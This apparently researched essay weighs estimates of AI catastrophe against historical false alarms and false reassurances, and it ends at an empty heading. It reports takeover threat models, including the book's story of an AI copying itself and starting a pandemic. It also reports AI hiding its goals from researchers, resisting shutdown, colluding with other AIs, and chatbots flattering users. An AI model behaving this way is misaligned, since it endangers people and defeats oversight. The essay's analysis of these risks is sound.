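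Belief and Plausibility can show whether ignorance matters to a particular decision. Suppose a star on the die means a disaster. If a precaution has a threshold probability of 10%, it is worth taking even if none of the hidden sides has a star. If the threshold is 80%, it isn't worth taking even if they all do. The choice depends on the hidden sides only if the threshold is between 17% and 67%, and then it may be worth paying to look at one.

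For AI, however, almost every threshold for action could fall between the Belief of 0.1% and the Plausibility of 99.7%, so a cautious official could justify nearly any precaution and a sceptical one could reject nearly all of them. Lohn suggests that high Plausibility may lead governments to act more aggressively. But any claim with no evidence for or against it has a Plausibility of 100%, including a claim that a precaution will itself cause a disaster. To decide which precautions to take, officials still need either a probability or a rule for acting without one.

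### Expecting to change your mind

One way to check a forecaster without waiting for a catastrophe is to ask how she expects her estimate to change. Carlsmith points out that her estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1%, she should therefore see at most a 10% chance that her estimate will ever reach 10%.

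Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% but expects her estimate to reach 10% in 200 of a thousand possible futures. If her estimate is right when it reaches 10%, catastrophe happens in twenty of those 200 futures. A 1% chance allows for only ten in the whole thousand, so her estimate today should be at least 2%. By the same reasoning, she should give at most a 50% chance to her estimate ever doubling.

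Many people who dismiss the danger may fail this test. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01%, but says she would raise it to 1% if AI systems took over most AI research, and thinks there is a 50% chance that they will. Her estimate should already be at least 0.5%, fifty times her stated figure. She may be waiting for AI systems to take over that research before she takes the danger seriously, even though she already gives this even odds.

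People can still sometimes expect to become more worried. Carlsmith gives the example of someone in a boat on a river who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them. Their chance of dying is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. They will probably find no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. But there is a 20% chance that they will find the sign and their estimate will fall to zero, so the average is still 8%. Someone who thinks powerful AI is likely and probably safe could similarly become a little more worried as it gets closer, and then much less worried if it turns out to be safe.

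Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule himself. He had originally put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of the dangerous kind of AI becoming possible at 65%, which implied that if such AI were possible, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe. He thinks the first number was too low, and didn't claim that new evidence justified the whole change. He also thinks people should correct a bad estimate even if it makes them look inconsistent.

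The rule applies to one person's beliefs, so it can't show that AI researchers made a mistake when their median estimate rose from 5% to 10% in a year. Different people answered the two surveys, and some may have seen evidence that surprised them. An estimate can also follow the rule and still be inaccurate, since someone could say 1% all her life and be wrong the whole time.

The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.9% puts survival at 0.1%, so they should give at most a 1% chance that evidence will ever lower their estimate of catastrophe to 90%.

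## The argument for near-certain doom

Few people have argued for near-certain doom as fully as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods and knowledge like today's, every person on Earth will die.

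The "if" matters because the chance of extinction also depends on whether anyone builds a superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem*, a summary of the argument that both men helped to write, puts that chance at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky has sometimes gone further. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Someone who is 95% sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will stop anyone from building one, should put the chance of extinction at 57%. To reach 99.5%, they would have to be nearly certain both that someone will build a superintelligence and that it would kill everyone.

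### Knowing the ending but not the route

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the extinction would happen. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the passage in their book's introduction that explains why they think this doesn't matter. You can be confident that your lottery ticket won't win without knowing which numbers will be drawn. Everyone knows that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can trace its every molecule. A beginner who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can predict that he will lose without being able to predict its moves.

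The book includes a long story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, says the story "isn't a prediction", because even a few plausible choices make any particular path very unlikely. It claims that nearly all the other paths end the same way.

MIRI thinks most of the goals an AI could have would leave no room for human life, so a bad outcome is more likely than a good one. Some people say the two are equally likely because nobody knows what a superintelligence would do. MIRI compares this to giving yourself a 50% chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose.

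MIRI is right that ignorance doesn't make the odds even. But we can predict the lottery because we know the draw gives every ticket the same chance, and training an AI isn't a random draw from all possible goals. Suppose only one goal in a million is compatible with human survival. If training picked a goal at random, humanity would have a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. If training made each of the safe goals a million times more likely than each of the others, the chance would be about 50%. We can therefore conclude very little from the number of unsafe goals until we know how strongly training favors the safe ones.

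### What a superintelligence would want

The argument starts from the claim that someone will eventually build a superintelligence if nobody stops them. Company executives say they plan to, and they expect to profit from it. AI that can do AI research could speed up the work. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while the width of the birth canal limits the size of human brains. MIRI doesn't say when someone will build a superintelligence. Critics who reject MIRI's confidence in doom mostly accept this part of the argument. One reviewer, who puts the overall risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, still thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will build superintelligent agents.

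Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a superintelligence would pursue goals in the sense that Stockfish "wants" to win. Stockfish defends its pieces, sets traps, and changes its plan when an opponent interferes. Long projects keep running into unexpected obstacles, so an AI that can finish such projects must be good at getting around obstacles and must not give up. Companies want AI that can do long projects, so they will train it to behave this way.

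Most people pursue goals for years without trying to conquer the Earth, so persistence doesn't imply unlimited ambition. MIRI answers that an AI wouldn't need any special desire for power, because gaining resources and control, and making sure that nobody switches it off, would help it achieve almost any goal. This is convincing for an AI that always wants more of something, but less so for one that would be satisfied with finishing a particular bridge. Nobody knows which kind of superintelligence training would produce.

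The argument depends most on the premise that a powerful AI would have the wrong goals. Companies grow modern AI more than they design it. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the AI behaves well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the AI is aiming at. Evolution shaped humans in a similar way. It favored people who survived and had children, and people came to want things that used to help with this, such as sweet and fatty food. Now that they can make ice cream, they eat it even when it harms them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI trained to be helpful will want things that went along with helpfulness in training but have little to do with it once the AI is powerful.

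Kraus replies that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI companies can pause training, test the AI in situations designed to expose misbehavior, and change their methods. They also have to sell useful products and obey the law. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, points out that modern AI learns from human writing and has mostly misbehaved for recognizable reasons. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because flattery keeps people using the product. The book's example of strange behavior is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, but Collier notes that by 2025 companies had become fairly good at preventing such behavior.

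Collier also noticed that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. He thought then that an AI's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. If he would expect alien goals whether people grew AI or wrote it, learning that they grow it shouldn't make him more confident. He could fairly answer that he has two arguments for the same conclusion. But Collier is right that the book uses the opacity of today's systems as evidence for its thesis, then dismisses their successes on the grounds that these systems can teach us almost nothing.

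### One chance to get it right

The authors respond to most evidence from current AI by arguing that methods that work on a weak AI may fail on a strong one. Engineers usually make progress by failing and trying again, which they couldn't do if the failure killed everyone. Tests beforehand are of limited use, since an AI may behave well only because it has no real opportunity to take over. MIRI compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

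Collier thinks this depends on a premise the book barely mentions, that AI will jump suddenly from below human ability to far above it. If AI improves gradually, the last safe system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, and researchers will have had many chances to learn. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky responded that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump.

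He has a point, because even if progress is gradual, there must be a first AI that could take over, and no test of earlier systems can fully reproduce that situation. But the odds depend heavily on the size of the jump. Suppose ten steps separate an AI that is safe to study from one that could kill everyone, and safety methods have an 80% chance of surviving each step. If AI makes all ten steps at once, the methods have an 11% chance of still working. If it makes them one at a time, and researchers can see and repair any failure along the way, only the last step is untested and the chance is 80%. The remaining 20% chance of extinction would still be appalling, but extinction would not be nearly certain.

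The second calculation assumes that failures would be visible. But an AI with the wrong goals might hide those goals at every step, and then nobody would repair anything. So the disagreement is partly about whether researchers can learn to detect an AI's goals before it is clever enough to deceive them.

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that people could use AI to work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that seeing a problem isn't the same as fixing it, and that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. They also say that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. The blog Bayesian Investor expects AI to become better than humans at predicting things before it becomes better than humans at getting its way. In between, people could ask it about the risks of different safety strategies. The book doesn't rule out such a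 period, though nobody has shown that it will occur.

### Whether it would win, and whether anyone would notice

MIRI argues that a superintelligence that didn't care about people would still have reasons to kill them. People need land, water and sunlight that it could use for something else, and they might build a rival superintelligence. Even if it ignored them, its factories could soon make the planet too hot to live on. Some economists' reasoning suggests that it would do better to trade with us, because a stronger party can gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people once depended on horses, but when cars arrived they turned many horses into glue rather than continuing to trade with them.

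The authors are just as confident that humanity would lose. They ask readers to imagine a small country of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do, completing about two hundred years of thought every week. Fighting them would be like sending cavalry from 1825 against a modern army.

Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. Cells take time to grow and machines take time to build, however fast you think. MIRI itself says that a car a hundred times faster wouldn't let you do your shopping a hundred times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to reduce these delays by running simulations, learning more from existing data, and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. This would help, but nobody knows how much. Kraus also thinks there could be billions of other capable AIs by then, and people could use some of them to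 watch for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on our side either, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another against us. That is a serious reply, but it again assumes that alignment is extremely hard, so it adds no separate reason to be confident of doom.

Finally, Kraus asks what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. In the Sable story, the company behind an AI that can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting AI. A commenter on *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong similarly argues that if AIs about as capable as people exist for several years before superintelligence, superintelligence will arrive in a very different world from ours.

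The authors doubt that alarm would do much good, and write that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". There is plenty of historical evidence for this view, and some against it. MIRI also warns that by the time the danger is obvious, economies may depend on AI so heavily that governments find it hard to shut down. But the authors have no special knowledge of politics, and they don't entirely believe this prediction themselves. They wrote the book to persuade governments to agree a treaty, which would be pointless if nothing could make governments act.

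### How sure every step must be

The reviewer who puts the risk at 2.6% lists five ways humanity could escape, estimates the chance that each one fails if the ones before it have failed, and multiplies the estimates. Multiplying in this way can give too low a figure, which is Yudkowsky's multiple-stage objection. But if any one of the five would save us, we can use the same list to see how confident a person must be to put the risk much higher. The first column below gives the reviewer's estimates. The next two change some of them in the book's favor, and the last shows one set of figures that would produce Yudkowsky's 99.5%.

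| Chance that this way out fails | Reviewer | Alignment is very hard | Warnings also do little | Near-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 30% | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Researchers find better methods | 30% | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| An early scare leads people to shut AI down | 40% | 40% | 90% | 99.9% |
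| The AI is unable to overpower humanity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 99.9% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 2.6% | 23% | 52% | 99.5% |

Someone who accepts everything the book says about alignment, but not its claims about politics or an AI's ability to win, would put the probability of doom at 23%. That would justify drastic measures, but it is far below 99.5%, which leaves each way of avoiding doom only about one chance in a thousand.

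Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the ways out fail together because each requires people to understand AI much better than they do now. This is plausible for the second and third rows of the table, but much less so for a scare that leads to a shutdown, since people can be frightened into stopping something they don't understand. Bayesian Investor reminds readers of Arthur C. Clarke's rule that distinguished elderly scientists are usually right about what is possible and usually wrong about what is impossible. On this view, we should worry when Yudkowsky and Soares describe what AI could do, but they are overconfident when they rule out ways of making it safe.

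### When the argument itself may be wrong

However high a probability an argument gives, the argument may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this model uncertainty. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, the figure an expert's report gives. P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is unsound. An unsound argument for doom doesn't prove we are safe, so this second figure usually isn't zero.

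An argument that doom is 99% likely may itself be unsound. If it has an 80% chance of being sound, and the risk would be 10% if it isn't, the overall probability of doom is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81%. This result depends on the 80% and 10% figures, which are both guesses.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Doom if the risk is otherwise 10% | Doom if the risk is otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
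| 95% | 95% | 97% |
| 80% | 81% | 89% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 20% | 28% | 60% |

All of these figures are below 99%, but none is small. Even someone who thinks the argument is probably wrong should be very worried if they give it a 20% chance of being right.

Doubt has a much larger proportional effect on very low estimates. Suppose a report puts the risk of some experiment at one in a million, but there is a 0.1% chance that the report is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and the risk is one in a thousand if the report is flawed. The overall estimate is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's.

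The true flaw rate may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time.

They distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the general theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly to the case, or the calculations may contain a mistake. An argument that is 99.9% likely to have an adequate theory, 99% likely to apply it well and 99.9% likely to contain no calculation mistakes has about a 98.8% chance of being sound. The case for AI doom involves almost no calculation, so its weak points are the theory and the model. Collier's complaint is mostly about the model. The theory may correctly describe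 some possible superintelligence but be wrong about the kind that companies produce by training on human text.

### Ignition and Castle Bravo

The wartime calculation that an atomic explosion couldn't set fire to the atmosphere is a reassuring argument. The physicists concluded that ignition was impossible, so P(X|A) was zero, but P(X) was slightly higher because they might have overlooked something. If the chance of a flaw was one in a thousand, and the chance of ignition given a flaw was also one in a thousand, the risk was one in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that would have been about 2,300 expected deaths.

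Nuclear physicists did overlook something nine years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. Instead it broke up and produced more fuel for the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers were experts with strong reasons to get the answer right, but their model left out an important reaction.

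Trusting the ignition calculation could still have been reasonable. An error that multiplies a yield by two and a half is harmless if the safety margin is much wider. A second, independent argument also helps a great deal because, as Ord and colleagues point out, the chance that both arguments are flawed is smaller than the chance that either one is. If two independent arguments against ignition each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the risk in the example would fall to one in a billion. The arguments have to be truly independent, though, because two teams that both ignored lithium-7 would have agreed with each other and both been wrong.

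### Whether surprises would help

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, Langosco (2023) argues that pessimists should not worry less just because the future is hard to predict, though people often tell them to. Soares's lottery ticket makes much the same point. Langosco distinguishes situations where success is the default from those where failure is. In commercial aviation, an accident usually requires several things to go wrong together. By contrast, when a programmer writes something unfamiliar, the program will probably crash the first time, and if she fixes one bug, the next one will crash it anyway. If a company's head of computer security believes that its systems are insecure, nobody should be reassured to learn that she doesn't fully understand them.

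Langosco illustrates this with someone whose model gives a 99% chance of doom. That person knows the model is probably wrong in many ways, but thinks most technical surprises would make things worse. Some surprises could help, such as regulation that delays AI by ten years or unexpectedly good tools for seeing what an AI is thinking, and allowing for these lowers the person's estimate to 90%. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, that drop is reasonable if the person is about 90% sure of the argument and thinks the risk would be 10% if the argument is wrong. If they think the risk would then be 50%, being 82% sure is enough. Langosco doesn't himself put the risk above 90%, and he says the right adjustment for surprises is debatable.

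Langosco is right that "you can't be sure" isn't an argument for safety. But as one reader objected under his post, treating failure as the default already assumes much of what people disagree about. We expect computer systems to be insecure because there are real attackers and a long history of break-ins, whereas it is an open question whether a superintelligence would be an attacker. The model could also be wrong because training turns out to produce decent goals quite easily, which would be a very good surprise. Langosco accepts that his post doesn't show that AI is more like the unfamiliar program than the airliner.

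The same doubt makes it hard to dismiss the danger. There are several ways to estimate the risk, and someone who isn't an expert has no good reason to rely entirely on one of them. She might be an agnostic, and divide her credence among them like this:

| Way of estimating the risk | Risk it suggests | Her credence in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity has always survived so far | 0.01% | 70% | 0.007% |
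| Ask AI researchers | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Look at species that met a more intelligent rival | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Accept the argument for near-certain doom | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |

Her overall estimate is about 6%, although she thinks the most reassuring method is probably the right one. She gives the book's argument only a 2% chance of being right, but it still accounts for almost a third of the total. To get the total below one in a million, she would have to give that argument less than about a one-in-a-million chance and nearly rule out the two methods above it, and few people understand the future of AI well enough to be that confident.

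Agnosticism also has a weakness, because its figures are rough guesses. With other reasonable weights she could have arrived at 1% or 20%. Anyone could also push up her estimate by adding another frightening argument to the list, much as Pascal's mugger does by promising a larger reward. She can only tell whether an argument belongs on the list by examining its premises. Agnosticism is a sensible position for someone who hasn't done that yet. It also gives her a reason to doubt estimates of both 99.5% and one in a million, even from people who have.

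### What would justify a credence near 0 or near 1

The philosopher Huw Price thinks those who dismiss the danger have more to prove than those who raise it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) compares this with a criminal trial, where the prosecution carries the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is so bad. With extinction, the worst mistake is to ignore a real danger. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio similarly wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". Homeland Security News Wire instead puts the burden on those who predict catastrophe, because their claims are extraordinary and most people have to take them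 on trust from the companies that build AI.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Price is discussing when a danger deserves attention, and a larger potential loss does lower the probability required for that. But the size of the loss can't justify a high credence that it will happen. Claiming that doom is either nearly certain or nearly impossible requires extraordinary evidence.

Price's main example shows what can happen when people skip the evidence. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. In January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers had overruled them. A loss was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers',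 so after the explosion, even someone who had been 99% sure the managers were right should have been about 91% sure the engineers were.

A safety record alone can't justify a credence near 0. Even a million superintelligences that had done no harm would not show that the risk from the next one was below one in ten million, and no such record exists. A single argument can't justify it either, because arguments often contain flaws. A sceptic would need several independent reasons for safety, each sufficient by itself. For example, researchers might be able to read an AI's goals reliably, and separately have good evidence that intelligence far beyond ours gives little extra power. If there were three such reasons and each was 90% reliable, the chance that all three would fail would be 0.1%. A sceptic could defend a risk estimate of 0.1% this way, but would have to show that the reasons are independent.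 Defending an estimate of one in a million would require something much closer to the ignition calculation, with well-tested physics and a wide margin.

A series of successful predictions would be the most persuasive evidence for being nearly certain that a superintelligence, if built, would kill everyone. Proponents would have to predict which safety methods will fail as AI becomes more capable, and how, and researchers who expected those methods to work would have to find that they don't. Yudkowsky's record so far doesn't support that degree of trust. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* notes that until at least 1999 he expected powerful nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, no later than 2010, and to cause human extinction by default. He was about 20 then and has since changed his mind about a great deal, so this shouldn't count for much against his present argument. But someone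 who assigns a probability of 99.5% is claiming to be wrong about only one in 200 such claims.

Unconditional near-certainty of doom would also require evidence about how people behave. People would have to see clear signs of danger and keep building anyway, in every country able to do so. If that happens, a credence of 90% or more will be reasonable even for someone who doubts parts of the book.

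## The costs of false alarm and false reassurance

A precaution can turn out to be unnecessary without having been a mistake, like the town's grit on most nights. To judge whether it was a mistake, we have to ask whether people believed more than the evidence supported, and whether their actions made sense given their beliefs. The same questions apply when officials say there is no danger and a disaster follows.

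### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a recruit at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, died after joining an overnight hike while sick with swine flu. Experts linked the virus to the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Thirteen men at the camp had fallen ill and up to 500 had caught the virus, but nobody could find it spreading anywhere else.

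*The Swine Flu Affair*, which Neustadt and Fineberg wrote for the US health secretary, reconstructs what happened next. On 10 March a committee of experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of them put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they didn't tell one another these figures. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. He had just written in the New York Times that one came every eleven years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968. CDC's director, David Sencer, then sent the government a memo in which he called a pandemic "a strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating 213 million people in three months.

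President Ford agreed, and vaccinations began on 1 October, although no second outbreak had appeared. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the vaccinations on 16 December because more vaccinated people than expected were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and occasionally kill. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* cites CDC's estimate of about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which comes to roughly 450 among 45 million.

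Even the lowest of the experts' private estimates was enough to justify making a vaccine. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic a tenth as deadly as the one in 1918, which would have killed 50,000 people, and that vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. The programme would then have saved 500 lives on average. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives its direct cost as $137 million, or less than $500 million in 2006 dollars. That is under $1 million per life saved, far below the Department of Transportation's figure of $7 million per life.

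But making the vaccine didn't commit anyone to injecting it, and Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have made the two decisions separately. Only production was urgent, because the manufacturers were about to slaughter the roosters they needed to fertilise eggs. One expert, Russell Alexander, asked the committee what evidence would make the country stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him. CDC's staff had already rejected a stockpile, arguing that a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers would spread the virus faster than that. Some state health officials later said they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have set a public trigger for starting vaccinations, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

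Reuel Stallones, one of the experts, explained the decision with four boxes, divided by whether a pandemic came and whether there was a vaccination programme. He thought public health would suffer avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. This assumes that a programme has no downside if no pandemic comes, so any chance of a pandemic, however small, would justify one. He left out the programme's harms, which included paralysis in some of the people vaccinated.

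Refusing to state a probability also made it hard to change course. Ford's advisers told him in March that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown, which was still true in August. Suppose someone had instead put the probability at 10% in March, and thought that any pandemic would have an even chance of appearing by October. After a summer with no sign of one, they would have lowered their estimate to about 5%. Vaccinating everyone might still have been better than doing nothing, but the case for waiting with a full stockpile would have been much stronger.

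Thirty years later, Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar defended the programme, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, and that the benefits would have far outweighed the harm if the virus had spread. They also accepted that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix was open to serious debate. The experts' private probability estimates were mostly reasonable, so the main fault was in the response. But the public heard about 1918 and a strong possibility of another pandemic, when the most likely outcome had always been no pandemic.

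### Ehrlich's famines

The biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by announcing that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed several million people in that decade, often because of war or bad government, but this was far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted. New varieties of wheat had already begun to raise harvests when the book appeared, and India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

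In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of the metals was higher in 1990, and Ehrlich's side would pay if it was lower. The world's population grew by about 800 million during the decade, but the price of the metals fell by more than half, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

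The bet is weaker evidence against Ehrlich than the missing famines, though people often treat it as the refutation. It was about metals, and the outcome over a single ten-year period depends heavily on luck. Economists who later reran the bet over other decades of the twentieth century found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. His famine forecast, by contrast, specified a deadline and a death toll, and it was wrong about both.

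For wheat, the dates don't support the defence that Ehrlich's warning helped to prevent the famines. Norman Borlaug had joined the breeding programme in Mexico in 1944, and India was importing his seeds by 1966, before the warning was published. Ehrlich had also said that no programme could prevent the deaths.

Ehrlich was too certain that mass famine was coming, and this led to worse responses. Someone who gave mass famine a 20% chance would have had good reason to pay for plant breeding, grain reserves and voluntary contraception. Ehrlich thought the famines were unavoidable, and he favored ending food aid to countries he considered beyond saving, including India. He also wrote that the United States should have pressed India to sterilize all men with three or more children. During its state of emergency in the mid-1970s, India's government sterilized about eight million people in one year,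 many under pressure or by force. Many other people and institutions were alarmed about population, so nobody can say how much Ehrlich's book contributed.

### The year-2000 problem

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. By most estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Some people stockpiled food because they expected power cuts, bank failures or worse, but very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

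We would expect a quiet New Year in 2000 if the computer repairs had worked, but also if there had never been much to repair. A successful precaution removes the evidence that it was necessary, a problem called the preparedness paradox. If you had thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause chaos, and that the repairs were 95% likely to prevent it, the quiet New Year should have lowered your 50% estimate only to about 49%.

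Italy and South Korea spent much less than the United States on fixing the Y2K bug and had few problems, which suggests that much of the American spending was wasted. But they also used software that its makers had already fixed, and many of their businesses depended less on computers. The bug could do damage where nobody caught it. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in early 2000 and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

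Engineers could also test for the danger beforehand by setting a computer's clock forward and seeing whether the computer failed. Many failed, so the belief that they needed repairing was correct. The people who expected civilisation to collapse had much less evidence. They had to assume that thousands of separate faults would get past the engineers and then combine.

### L'Aquila, 2009

For months in early 2009, small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, claimed he could predict a large one by measuring radon gas, and his warnings caused alarm. On 31 March the government sent some of the country's leading earthquake scientists to the city for a meeting. Bernardo De Bernardinis, an official at the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed that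 people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

The scientists were right that a large earthquake was unlikely and that nobody could predict one. But small tremors raise the chance of a large earthquake, and they don't release enough energy to prevent it. De Bernardinis had wrongly presented the risk as zero and the tremors as a good sign.

Evacuating L'Aquila would probably still have been a mistake. Suppose the chance of a large earthquake was 1 in 2,000 each night, and that it would kill one in a hundred people asleep in old stone houses. Each of those people then had a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying that night. If a life is valued at $7 million, avoiding that risk was worth $35, so an evacuation costing $100 a night for each person would not have been justified. But many families in the city traditionally spent the night outdoors after a tremor,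 losing only some sleep. Relatives of the dead testified that people had stayed in bed that night because they had been reassured.

In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter. Two years later an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions. Officials had been so anxious to counter Giuliani's false alarm that they gave a false reassurance.

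### What false alarms do to the next warning

A good warning system has to give many false alarms. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 20%, almost four in five warnings issued just above that threshold will be false alarms. People may then stop listening to warnings.

Tornado forecasters worry about false alarms, which make up about 75% of tornado warnings in the United States, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. Warning people earlier saved about as many lives as reducing false alarms. Because forecasters usually have to trade one for the other,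 changing the threshold for a warning would gain little.

In surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, however, Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no sign that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take shelter. Simmons and Sutter's evidence has the advantage of counting deaths, while surveys depend on what people say they do. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that a statistical model misses. By 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings anyway and were more likely to miss tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that there was merit in reducing false alarms.

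Experiments can control conditions that the field studies can't. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people decide over a series of nights whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes such an experiment in detail. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. For different groups of students, the computer advised salting when that chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and the share of its warnings that were false ranged from 68% to 53%. Some students also saw the probability of a freeze.

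Showing students the probability of a freeze helped them more than reducing false alarms. With the best possible advice, 64% of the warnings were false. Students who always followed it would have lost an average of $920 a night. Those who saw only the advice made choices that would lose $1,050 on average, and those who also saw the probability would lose $991, which removes almost half of the avoidable loss. Raising the threshold to 30% cut false alarms only to 60% and made no significant difference. Students trusted the computer more when it gave fewer false alarms, but at 40% it missed too many freezes to be a good guide.

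### Whether talk of doom distracts from present harms

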